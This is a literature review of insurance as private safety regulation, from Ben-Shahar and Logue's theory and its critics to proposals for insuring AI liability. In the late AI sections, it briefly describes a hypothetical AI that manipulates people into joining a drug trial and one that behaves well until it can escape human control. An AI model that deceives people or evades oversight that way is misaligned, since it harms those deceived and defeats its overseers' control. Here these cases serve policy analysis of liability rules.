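# Insurance as Private Safety Regulation, from Ben-Shahar and Logue to AI Liability

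## How insurers can regulate safety: Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument

Insurers agree to cover other people's possible losses in return for a fixed fee, the premium. This spreads risk across many policyholders, who each pay a little so that the few who suffer a loss are not ruined. But insurers also act much like a safety agency when they inspect factories, give discounts for sprinklers, turn away applicants they think are dangerous and write conditions into their policies. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue built a general theory on this resemblance. They argued that private insurers already replace or supplement government safety regulation in several fields, and sometimes do the job better.

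Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, answer that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) takes up this dispute for the most advanced AI systems, using "net regulatory effect" to mean a reduction in harm, compared with having no insurance, after accounting for that extra carelessness. This test is demanding because people without insurance still have a reason to be careful, as the law can make them pay for the harm they do.

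Whether people who cause harm must pay for it depends on the legal rule. Under negligence liability, the victim must prove that the injurer was careless, while strict liability makes the injurer responsible without that proof. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed, whereas first-party insurance, such as health or homeowners' cover, pays for the policyholder's own losses. Before selling either kind, an insurer decides whom to insure, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting.

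### Moral hazard, and the argument before 2012

People have less incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it, a problem known as moral hazard. It is more worrying than usual in liability insurance because the person in danger had no part in the contract.

American courts disagreed early on about whether liability insurance makes companies careless. Insurers first sold it in the United States in the 1880s, and Abraham (2005), in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, describes the suspicion it had to overcome. In 1896 Maryland's highest court upheld a railroad's policy. The judges reasoned that the premium would depend on the "prudence, care, and skill" with which the railroad was run, so the company still had a motive to protect the public. Missouri's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 1909. The judge who wrote its opinion said he was "ignorant of human nature"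 if liability insurance did not encourage negligence. The Maryland judges assumed that an insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones and charge the careless ones more. Much of the later debate is about how often insurers can do this.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in 1982 how much depends on it. A later restatement, Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), has a convenient example. Someone faces a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000, and a $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7 percent. An insurer sets its price roughly by this rule:

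premium ≈ probability of loss × size of loss + the insurer's own costs

If we ignore the insurer's costs, full cover is worth $10,000 without the precaution and $7,000 with it. If the insurer can observe the precaution, it can offer a $3,000 discount. A policyholder buys a precaution when the discount exceeds its price, which in this case is $1,000. The policyholder therefore still has a financial reason to be careful, even though the insurer bears the entire risk.

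Suppose instead that the insurer cannot observe care. A fully insured person now gains nothing by spending the $1,000, so nobody spends it and the premium stays at $10,000. If the policy pays only $60,000, the policyholder bears the other $40,000 of the loss. Cutting the chance of loss by three percentage points then saves the policyholder $1,200 on average, which is more than the precaution costs. The insurer can foresee this and charge $4,200, which is 7 percent of $60,000. The policyholder has to bear some risk to have a reason to take care, and that reason is still weaker than it would be without insurance. Shavell concludes that policyholders generally take some care under such policies but tend to take less than the ideal amount.

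Even the favourable half of this result is modest by Trout's test. An uninsured person who understood the odds and could pay the $100,000 would also buy the precaution, so in that case insurance only preserves the incentive that liability created. Insurance can leave people safer than liability alone only if it supplies something that injurers lack.

Other scholars had meanwhile described insurers working to improve safety. Abraham himself coined the phrase "surrogate regulation" in 1986 for liability insurers' new task of policing toxic and environmental risks.

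### Why an insurer would want safety

Ben-Shahar and Logue credit both forerunners, then make the bolder claim that insurance can reduce, and sometimes solve, moral hazard and related incentive problems. They argue that insurers supply know-how as well as incentives.

Economists usually assume that policyholders know more about their own risk than insurers do. In the condensed version of their article, published by the Cato Institute in 2013, Ben-Shahar and Logue object that this assumption fails to distinguish between two kinds of knowledge. A homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but seldom knows how much they reduce the expected damage or whether that reduction is worth the cost. An insurer can work this out from a large file of past claims. Even a company buying liability cover may not realise how much a simple precaution would save until an insurer puts a price on it.

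Competition gives insurers a motive to use what they know about preventing losses. In Shavell's example, an insurer that requires the $1,000 precaution can sell full cover for about $7,000, so the customer spends $8,000 in total. A rival that ignores precautions has to charge $10,000 and loses the customer. Cheaper cover also attracts people who could not afford insurance before. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for each covered loss it prevents. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that this gives insurers a reason to reduce losses even where competition is weak.

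Most policies run for only one year, however, and Logue concedes that an insurer will tend to ignore losses that occur after its policy has lapsed. A precaution that costs money now and prevents accidents five years later may mainly benefit a different insurer.

### Tools before a loss

The basic tool is the differentiated premium, a lower price for more careful customers. Insurers get the information they need to set it from long application forms, backed up by health tests or site surveys, and from rating bureaus, industry bodies that pool claims data from many companies. They also use experience rating, adjusting each policyholder's premium to its own record of losses. An insurer that charged everyone the same would risk losing its safest customers to a rival whose prices matched risk more closely.

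Car insurers have since refined the technique with tracking devices that record how a customer drives. Ben-Shahar (2023), in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?*, reports that this pricing leads to safer driving and reduces fatal accidents by almost a third. This is good evidence that finer pricing changes behaviour, but it does not show that insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones, because drivers without a tracked policy normally have an ordinary one.

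When an insurer cannot monitor a policyholder's precautions, it can leave the policyholder to bear part of any loss. A deductible is a fixed amount that the policyholder pays first on each loss, and a copayment is a share of the loss. Both work on the same principle as Shavell's $60,000 policy. They suit precautions that are cheap and highly effective, because the policyholder can avoid nearly all deductible payments by spending a little on prevention.

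An insurer can also refuse to insure someone, and so decide who may take part in activities that require insurance. Most people cannot buy a house without a mortgage, and lenders will not grant one without homeowners' insurance. Most American states forbid driving without liability insurance.

Coaching is the insurer's tool most like a government inspection. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine a landfill's construction and waste disposal. The economist Victor Goldberg saw an advantage in selling inspection and insurance together, because the inspector's pay then depends on whether the inspection works. Yet Logue finds surprisingly little direct instruction, given its promise, and suspects that the law is partly responsible. In most American states, an insurer that carelessly performs a safety inspection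 may have to compensate the people who get hurt. Some insurance officials told Logue in interviews that they hold back for this reason, but he could not check their claim without insurers' private data.

Insurers also promote private safety codes that go beyond the legal minimum. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite environmental insurers that give discounts of up to 30 percent to firms that join a private management scheme with stricter standards and on-site audits.

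LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an owner hides in a car so that police can find the car after a theft. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so they steal fewer cars overall, and the owner's neighbours benefit too. Because the owner cannot charge the neighbours for this benefit, too few people buy the device. An insurer that covers many cars in the same city also saves money on the neighbours' cars, and it can pass some of that saving on to the buyer. Ben-Shahar and Logue see the premium discounts for LoJack, which are often 20 percent, as an example of this.

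The reasoning is sound, but the LoJack example makes it look stronger than it is. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that in high-crime areas one more LoJack brought society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost, and that insurers' discounts were well below the level those benefits would justify. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the owner and the insurer together received less than a tenth of the benefit directly. An insurer gains from the general fall in theft only on the cars it covers. Part of the discount also reflects smaller losses on the insured car itself, since the average loss from a theft was about $1,000 for cars with LoJack and about $4,000 for cars without. So insurers can capture some, but not all, of the benefit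 that individual buyers cannot.

Insurers face the same difficulty with research, since safety knowledge helps all of them, whoever pays for it. American car insurers therefore share the cost of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Buyers use the ratings to choose safer cars, and manufacturers respond with better designs. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that the institute was doing this long before the federal road safety agency published comparable ratings, and that its tests cover more features, such as roof strength. Property insurers have built a facility that simulates hurricanes and other hazards, hoping to do the same for houses.

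The last of the tools insurers use before a loss is pressure on government. Car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags. Property insurers grade towns on their building codes and how well officials enforce them, and individual companies may use the grades to set premiums. Lax rules can therefore lead to higher premiums, which give residents a reason to complain to the officials who write the rules.

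### Tools after a loss

When a policyholder reports a loss, the insurer's adjuster investigates it, measures it and negotiates a payment. Ben-Shahar and Logue count this claims management as regulation because adjusters use routine procedures every day to settle questions of fault that would otherwise go to court.

Insurers also limit the damage once an accident has happened. Most policies require policyholders to take reasonable steps to limit a loss or forfeit cover. Car insurers often control the choice of repair shop, and environmental insurers the choice of clean-up contractor. Liability insurers generally provide the policyholder's legal defence. Their experience in choosing lawyers and managing cases keeps legal costs down, though lower legal costs do not by themselves make anyone safer.

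Exclusions are clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy's cover, which gives policyholders a reason to prevent that loss. The standard example is harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. Specialised pollution policies generally exclude gradual leaks but cover sudden ones, because a firm is more likely to know about a slow leak and let it continue. Shavell offers a rationale for these exclusions. People want insurance even under a negligence rule, since courts make mistakes, attention lapses and employees slip up. But they have little reason to pay for cover against choices they fully control, because avoiding the choice costs less than the higher premium.

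Finally, an insurer can rescind a policy, cancelling it retroactively and refusing the claim, if the customer obtained it by a material misstatement. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, though critics object that it leaves people without cover when they need it. Checking only the applications of people who later claim is much less expensive than checking them all, and it still gives every applicant a reason to answer truthfully. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers might abuse the power, for instance by asking vague questions to give themselves an excuse to rescind later, and they look to the courts to punish that.

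### Insurers compared with government

Ben-Shahar and Logue ask whether insurers regulate safety better than agencies and courts do, not whether they regulate it perfectly. Agencies can inspect only a small sample of what they oversee, and nobody pays them by results. Courts see only the evidence that the parties bring. By contrast, an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, and goes out of business if it keeps doing so.

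Government safety standards are usually mandates that bind everyone regardless of cost, while insurers can offer a premium discount for each precaution and let customers choose. Suppose a $1,000 safety device would prevent $3,000 of expected harm at one factory and $500 at another. A mandate would force both to install it. If the discounts match the reduction in expected harm, only the first factory will install the device, and the second will pay a higher premium instead. An agency must know the device's costs and benefits at each site to write the mandate well, but an insurer needs to know only the benefits, because its customers know their own costs.

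Premiums of this kind resemble what economists call a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity is expected to impose on others. Such a charge affects how much of the activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. If a shipping company's liability premium rises with every cargo of oil, the company has a reason to ship less. The resemblance is closest under strict liability, where the insurer pays for all the harm the policyholder causes. Under a negligence rule, the premium reflects only the harm that a court would attribute to carelessness.

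The comparison with a tax also shows that premiums depend on the courts. A liability insurer bases its premium on what the customer is likely to owe, which can be much less than the harm the customer causes. Shavell lists the usual reasons: victims cannot identify who hurt them, as in many pollution cases, or a lawsuit would cost more than it is worth. When liability is too low, even a skilled insurer will set the premium too low.

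Finally, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers turn negligence law's vague standard into clearer rules. The law requires people to take due care, but they often learn what that meant only when a judge decides after an accident. Insurers can specify particular precautions beforehand. After an accident, their adjusters rely on presumptions, such as that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. These presumptions are crude and must sometimes assign fault wrongly, but drivers can know them in advance.

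Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that it matters which insurer does the regulating, and their main illustration is product safety. If manufacturers owe nothing for injuries, the cost falls on the victims' health, disability and life insurers. These first-party insurers are badly placed to reduce the risk. They do not know which lawnmower a customer bought or how often it runs, and they often insure whole groups without examining individuals. A product liability insurer underwrites one manufacturer at a time. It asks about designs, inspections, suppliers and sales volumes, and can set premiums based on what it learns. Ben-Shahar and Logue treat this as an argument for strict product liability, because that rule shifts the risk to the insurer best able to reduce it.

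Ben-Shahar and Logue make a similar argument about cars. An insurer that pays only for its own customer's injuries has reason to favour heavy vehicles, because they protect the people inside. A liability insurer also pays for injuries to people in the other car, so its premiums reflect the harm a heavier vehicle can do to them.

### Limits and proposed extensions

Ben-Shahar and Logue grant that some insurance does create moral hazard, and that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's. Logue later described the limits more fully. An insurer can only raise the price, cancel the policy or refuse to pay; it cannot compel anyone. Many insurers barely adjust their premiums to behaviour because the information costs too much, and an insurer that takes no active part in safety may leave the public worse off than having no insurer.

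Liability insurance is also poor at regulating people who are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. In Shavell's example, a person with only $20,000 to lose values a $1,000 precaution at $600, which is 3 percent of $20,000, so they skip it. Full insurance also looks like a poor bargain to them, because four fifths of the premium would cover liabilities that bankruptcy would wipe out anyway. Logue concludes that insurance cannot regulate such people well unless the law makes them buy it. Even then, it works only if the insurer can observe how careful they are. Shavell shows that compulsory full coverage otherwise removes whatever caution they had.

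The 2012 article mostly gives examples of insurers using these tools, and seldom compares accidents with and without them. One exception is a study of fuel storage tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that accidents fell by more than 20 percent after a change of law moved owners from a government fund to private insurance, though this replaced one form of cover with another. In an admiring review for the law journal Jotwell (2012), Catherine Sharkey observed that some of the article's claims had yet to be tested empirically.

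Ben-Shahar and Logue proposed extending regulation by insurers to three new fields. In consumer contracts, buyers would insure against sellers who break their promises, and insurers would blacklist the worst offenders. eBay Motors already ran a similar scheme, with a fund that repaid defrauded car buyers up to $50,000. Ben-Shahar and Logue also took up an earlier proposal for insurers to police the accuracy of companies' financial statements. The third field was food safety. The US Food and Drug Administration lacks the inspectors to oversee the more than 120,000 farms that grow fresh produce, and The Regulatory Review's *Using Insurance to Regulate Food Safety* (2022) describes insurers that have begun to monitor farms' compliance with safety standards. Ten years after Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, these efforts were still at an early stage.

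## When insurance reduces harm and when it does not

In a 2022 article, Abraham and Schwarcz argue against what they call the regulation thesis, the claim that insurance can replace or significantly complement safety regulation. They acknowledge that insurers inspect factories and give discounts for sprinklers, but question whether such examples support the thesis. Suppose a factory would have four fires in ten years without insurance, six under a policy that ignores its precautions and five under a policy that rewards them. Rewarding precautions prevents one fire compared with ignoring them, but the factory still has one more fire than it would without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control, and they argue that insurers' safety tools almost always do no more than this.

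### Obstacles to doing better than no insurance

Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as just the absence of insurance. A firm that pays the first $50,000 of every loss would have paid that $50,000 without a policy. Trout finds this view misleading because even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour. That may be so, but a deductible that restored all the caution a firm lost by buying insurance would only make it as careful as it was when uninsured.

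Several things limit how much insurers do to reduce harm. Some underprice risk to win customers. Insurers also often fail to cooperate on safety research, though Trout regards the car insurers' crash-testing institute as an exception. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, add that safety advice can work so well that the customer no longer needs a policy. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits have another reason to hold back, because a director who has been warned about a danger is easier to sue if it materialises. Avraham and Porat report that these insurers neither require precautions nor monitor the companies they cover.

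A liability insurer avoids paying if an accident never happens, but also if the victim cannot prove who was at fault. When lawyers cost less than safety, Trout expects insurers to spend on lawyers rather than safety, and he considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He cites research by Shauhin Talesh on insurers that cover employers against claims by their staff. Talesh found that these insurers mostly coach employers on how to avoid being sued, and do much less to promote a healthy workplace.

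According to Trout, the critics accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and that insurers specialising in one industry can be quite good at reducing it. They also accept that compulsory insurance can help when injurers are judgment-proof. The two sides disagree about how common such cases are and how to recognise them.

### When liability alone is too weak

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something has already distorted an uninsured firm's incentive to take care. If the firm understands its risks, can pay for any harm it causes and faces courts that work well, insurance cannot improve on the care it already takes.

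Judgment-proofness is the standard example. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. A precaution costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent, reducing expected harm by $500,000 a year. The table shows what the firm itself saves by taking the precaution, ignoring the insurer's costs.

| Firm's position | Firm's yearly saving | Does it take the precaution? |
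|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, uninsured | $500,000 | Yes |
| Can pay in full, full cover at a flat premium | $0 | No |
| Can pay in full, full cover at a premium that tracks the precaution | $500,000 | Yes |
| Has $10 million, uninsured | $50,000 | No |
| Has $10 million, compulsory full cover at a tracking premium | $500,000 | Yes |
| Has $10 million, compulsory $25 million cover at a tracking premium | $175,000 | No |

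For the firm that can pay, even the best policy only restores the care that liability had already produced. Abraham and Schwarcz's criticism applies exactly to this case. But the firm with $10 million can never lose more than that, so halving the risk is worth only $50,000 to it. Under compulsory full cover, taking the precaution cuts its premium from $1 million to $500,000. If it takes the precaution, the yearly chance of an accident is half what it would be without insurance, which is a net regulatory effect.

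A smaller mandate can fail completely. With $25 million of cover, the precaution cuts the premium by $125,000. It also cuts the firm's expected loss of its own assets by $50,000, since the accident would cost far more than the policy pays. The total saving of $175,000 is still less than the precaution's $200,000 cost. In this example, the mandate works only if it requires more than $30 million of cover.

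The premium must also reflect whether the firm takes the precaution, or the mandate can backfire in the way Shavell described. If a measure halved the risk for $40,000, the firm with $10 million would buy it when uninsured, but not if it were required to carry full cover at a flat premium.

Insurance and the precaution together would cost this firm $700,000 a year, compared with an expected loss of $100,000 if it bought neither. Some firms in this position would shrink or close. That would also reduce accidents, but the public would lose some or all of what those firms produced.

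Real firms do not always fit this calculation. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its assets. A firm may be more careful than the table suggests if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it has a reason to cut safety spending even further if the main threat is weak sales.

Trout describes other distortions besides limited assets. Managers may be overconfident about disasters they have never seen, or expect the government to rescue the firm. Firms may neglect safety research because their competitors would benefit from it without paying. An insurer that covers most of an industry keeps more of the benefit from that research, and it does not care which of its customers wins the market.

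People may also take too little care out of ignorance, which Ben-Shahar and Logue had argued premium discounts can correct. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) suggest that people who want to avoid being sued might therefore take more care with insurance than without it. They raise this as a possibility, in an article written to prepare for interviews about lawyers' insurance.

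### What makes insurers effective

A distortion only creates room for improvement. Trout argues that the result then depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market.

Insurers pay more attention to large companies than to consumers because one inspection can protect a very large policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers take particular care over policies that pay more than about $100 million. Insurers also add less to safety when a dangerous product mainly hurts its buyers, because buyers, unlike people who live near a chemical plant, can punish the manufacturer by going elsewhere.

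A long delay between harmful conduct and the resulting claims weakens almost every tool insurers have. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the main wave of lawsuits came decades later. By then, a higher premium could not change what employers had done, and a deductible had no effect on a firm that no longer existed. Rappaport (2016) makes a similar distinction in American policing, sorting misconduct by the size of the legal claims and how long they take to arrive. He concludes that insurers could plausibly take over some regulation of police violence, but not yet of the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions.

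Trout has most confidence in mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. The members benefit directly from fewer losses, understand one another's business and can put pressure on careless members. He observes that nearly all the prominent success stories involve mutuals. This is some evidence for his view, although success stories do not show how often mutuals fail.

Competition may improve safety by pushing insurers to offer better safety services, or weaken it by pushing them to sell cheap policies and learn about the risk only as claims come in. A dominant insurer has less need to undercut competitors and keeps more of the return on its research. Trout does not try to measure the size of these effects.

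Trout finds that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases harm and at best reduces it slightly, while insurance for rare pollution disasters seems to reduce harm. One of his examples is the fuel storage tank study that Ben-Shahar and Logue also cited. But Trout expects government compensation funds, like the one that covered those tank owners before they switched to private insurance, to create the worst moral hazard. Private insurance can therefore lead to much less harm than such a fund and still lead to more harm than no insurance.

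### Workers' compensation

In the early twentieth century, American states began requiring employers to pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers covered these payments and sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls the results remarkable. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he attributes the decline to better technology and safety practices.

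That figure cannot show how much insurers contributed. Even without insurance, employers would have had a new reason to prevent injuries, because the law now made them pay for them. Machines were also improving, and the period included the Depression and a world war. Isolating the insurers' contribution would require a comparison with injury rates at similar employers that faced the same law but paid their own claims.

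There is better evidence that the price of this insurance matters. Harrington and Danzon, in *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, studied state controls on premiums. Their results suggest that the controls made injuries more frequent, more severe or both. When premiums cannot change with the expected cost of injuries, an employer that lets its workplace become more dangerous does not pay all of the added cost. This supports the worked example's claim that a flat premium removes the reason to take care. Like the storage tank study, however, this study compares one insurance arrangement with another, rather than insurance with no insurance.

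The economists Kniesner and Leeth (1991) proposed relying much more heavily on premiums. The federal workplace safety agency would stop setting mandatory standards and fining companies that break them, and would instead study hazards and inform firms and workers about them. Workers' compensation insurers would adjust each employer's premium more fully to its own injury record, a practice called experience rating. They assumed that experience rating was still incomplete some 80 years after workers' compensation began.

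### Oil and gas producers in Texas

An oil producer can drill for years and go bankrupt before anyone pays for the cleanup. Texas responded by requiring financial assurance, which is proof that money would be available for damage a producer caused. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of the requirement's effects, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), as strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, and that compulsory cover can improve the outcome.

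This is a better comparison than the workers' compensation record because the requirement applied to firms that could otherwise have escaped part of their liability. The worked example also suggests that a mandate should mostly affect small producers, because large ones already expect to pay for their accidents.

The study provides less evidence about insurers' role as inspectors, because firms can often meet a financial-assurance rule with a bond or a deposit, and the incentive may come simply from having more money at stake. Trout notes that economists disagree about whether insurance or a minimum level of assets is the better remedy. In some models, a minimum level of assets is better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance is better when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be.

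### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches and other attacks on computer systems. Early observers expected it to improve security. In 2006, *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* described how insurers could assess applicants' security and charge lower premiums to those with better protection. It concluded from insurers' practices and policies that they could deal with moral hazard.

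The later record is much less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) describes insurers that relied on long questionnaires. A company's answers could show that it used encryption, for example, but often not how well it had set the encryption up. Insurers feared that closer inspection would drive customers to competitors. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. This is close to the flat premium in the worked example.

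Cyber insurers also lacked data. American law required companies to report breaches of personal information but few other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, whether or not those customers had been careful.

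Insurers learned less than they should have even from their own claims. After an attack, an insurer usually supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers do not want a record of which safeguards were missing, because a victim could use it in court, so insurers struggle to learn which precautions work. According to Trout, lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked.

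Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, replies that insurers have begun to solve the information problem. Many continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of waiting for an annual form. They have also agreed to require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password. These changes could let insurers base premiums on how careful each customer is instead of charging a flat rate, but Trout gives no figures for how much they have reduced attacks.

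He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the risk adequately overall. In his view, even a crude premium based on company size discourages excessive activity. Such a premium is a weak form of regulation, because it rises with a company's revenue whether the company grows safely or recklessly. Insurers can also profit for years while the number of attacks increases.

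### When insurers benefit from danger

Insurers would have nothing to sell in a world without risk. Avraham and Porat argue that each insurer wants fewer claims under the policies it has already sold, but that the industry as a whole benefits if the world stays somewhat more dangerous than it should be. Their example is self-driving cars, which forecasters expected to prevent 90 percent of fatal crashes and shrink car insurance by 60 percent by 2050. Some commentators have accused insurers of lobbying to slow these cars down. Avraham and Porat take no position on whether insurers increase risk on purpose, and car insurers' campaign for mandatory airbags is some evidence against it. Their argument excludes extreme losses that strike many policyholders at once, which insurers try hard to prevent because they could go bankrupt.

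An insurer can have a reason to resist reform without wanting more harm. In *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*, Binder argues that insurers of American cities care more about keeping losses predictable than keeping them low. A change in policing might reduce misconduct, but it makes next year's claims harder to forecast.

Insurance can also encourage people other than the policyholder to cause harm. In *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020) describe American addiction clinics that profit when patients relapse and return, because insurers pay for each new stay. They also discuss kidnap insurance, which can make kidnapping more lucrative by helping families pay ransoms. Kidnappings tend to fall where governments ban such policies, though Siegelman and Parchomovsky admit that the evidence of causation is not robust. Ransomware raises the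 same concern, since an insurer that pays a ransom also funds the next attack. Deductibles and safety discounts do little to prevent these harms because they act on the policyholder, and someone else causes the harm.

### Whether the law should make insurers regulate

Logue considers whether more states should pass "Good Samaritan" laws, which prevent injured people from suing insurers over careless inspections. Insurers might then inspect more often, and they would not have to raise premiums to cover their own liability. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives them a reason to inspect properly, so the quality of inspections might fall.

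Logue also examines the opposite approach, a legal duty to regulate. An insurer would have to recommend or require precautions whenever a reasonable insurer would. The argument for this duty is strongest where the insurer can prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. The duty would be a major change because American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, though courts already make exceptions for some special relationships.

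A Good Samaritan law would do little about the failures in cyber insurance, where insurers avoided close inspection for fear of losing customers. A duty to regulate would bind competing insurers equally, so customers could not escape inspection by switching insurers. The duty would also expose insurers to claims for failing to prevent accidents, and some might respond by refusing to cover dangerous activities.

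## Proposals to regulate AI through liability insurance

Legal scholars have debated who should pay for harm caused by AI since about 2012, but at first they wrote little about insurance. The law professor Anat Lior, in *Insuring AI* (2022), argued that this was a serious omission. Under a liability rule, a company may have to pay for an accident, whereas an insurer can make its cover depend on particular precautions. Insurance can also settle in advance who will compensate the victim, which helps when several parties may have contributed to an accident.

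Lior gives two main reasons why AI is hard to insure. Insurers have few past losses on which to base a premium, and many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that even their makers cannot fully explain why they act as they do. But insurers can build on existing policies, because AI mostly takes over work that people already do, such as driving, and those policies cover most of that work.

Several of the schemes that Lior reviews are for self-driving cars, including manufacturers insuring their own cars, manufacturers taking responsibility for injuries, and a national insurance fund. An older idea, the "Turing Registry", would certify AI programs for a fee and pay for harm that certified programs caused. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, along with a compensation fund. In 2018 Britain took the simpler step of extending its existing compulsory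 motor insurance to self-driving cars.

Lior prefers the British approach, because neither insurers nor regulators have the knowledge or time to design a special AI policy before the technology spreads. She does not want to force every business that makes or uses AI to buy cover, but expects most to buy it anyway for fear of lawsuits. She takes no position on the right liability rule for AI, but thinks strict liability would give businesses the strongest reason to insure.

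She answers the moral hazard objection by arguing that insurers would require policyholders to meet safety standards to keep their cover. This applies Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument to AI, and it is open to Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that such conditions are only damage control.

*Innovating Liability* (Lior, 2023) places the proposal in a longer history, a "virtuous cycle" in which a new technology causes new kinds of loss, the law responds with liability rules, and businesses buy insurance that makes adopting the technology less risky for them. Sometimes they buy the insurance first, and it influences the rules. British fire insurers had a similar experience in the Industrial Revolution. They had based their premiums on domestic workshops, and from the 1790s fires in textile mills often cost them more than they collected. They gathered better information, adjusted their prices and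 influenced the design and materials of new mills.

Lior says three things help predict whether insurers will cover a new technology: whether they can make a profit, what regulation they expect, and whether one event could trigger claims on many policies at once. She wants regulators to ensure that cover is available. Her main concern, however, is the safe adoption of useful technology, which differs from reducing total harm. For example, better mills may burn less often, but insurance also helps people build more of them, so total fire damage may not fall.

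### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Liability insurance has little effect on safety if victims cannot win their lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to experts advising California on AI policy. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Requiring it to buy insurance would not solve the problem, because insurers base premiums on the company's expected liability rather than on the harm it might cause.

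Liability law for AI is unsettled. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Yet few precedents establish whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent causes harm. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation.

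In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for harm, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. He considers negligence law too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would consider whether an AI developer had taken the usual precautions, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider both questions, because it would pay for the harm even if it had taken those precautions.

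Mark Geistfeld points out in The ALI Adviser that many victims already have their own insurance. If strict liability leads businesses to insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the second layer of cover through higher prices, and the extra safety may not be worth that cost. This objection to strict liability is weaker for catastrophes, which most people's own policies would not fully cover.

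Even strict liability stops working when the damage is too large for anyone to pay. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, a disaster ten times worse would cost the developer no more. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to the victims' compensation when an accident could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for their injuries and also for the risk of catastrophe posed by a system that would deceive people.

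The remedy depends on how often such near misses occur:

largest harm that punitive damages can address ≈ near misses per catastrophe × largest amount that a company can insure

Suppose a company can insure at most $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the upper limit. Punitive damages could then address a catastrophe costing $20 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only $200 billion if there were ten. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, so ten near misses would be far too few for a disaster of that size. Weil admits that the method fails if near misses are rare. A system that behaved well until it could escape human control might cause none.

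### Whether AI would repeat the failures of cyber insurance

Clear liability would not by itself make insurers good at reducing risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have the same difficulties with AI as they had with cyberattacks. Trout replied to them in January 2026. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit from a larger market. He says he completed the research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

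Schwarcz and Wolff's first concern is that insurers lack data. Insurers can count crashes involving self-driving cars, but companies do not have to report many other AI incidents. Sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved, as when a criminal uses it to write malicious software. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a record of losses, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was at the start, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming), while nobody can cause a meltdown as a test. This is a good but partial answer. Red-teaming can reveal that a system will help an attacker, but an insurer also needs to know how many attackers will try and how much damage they will do.

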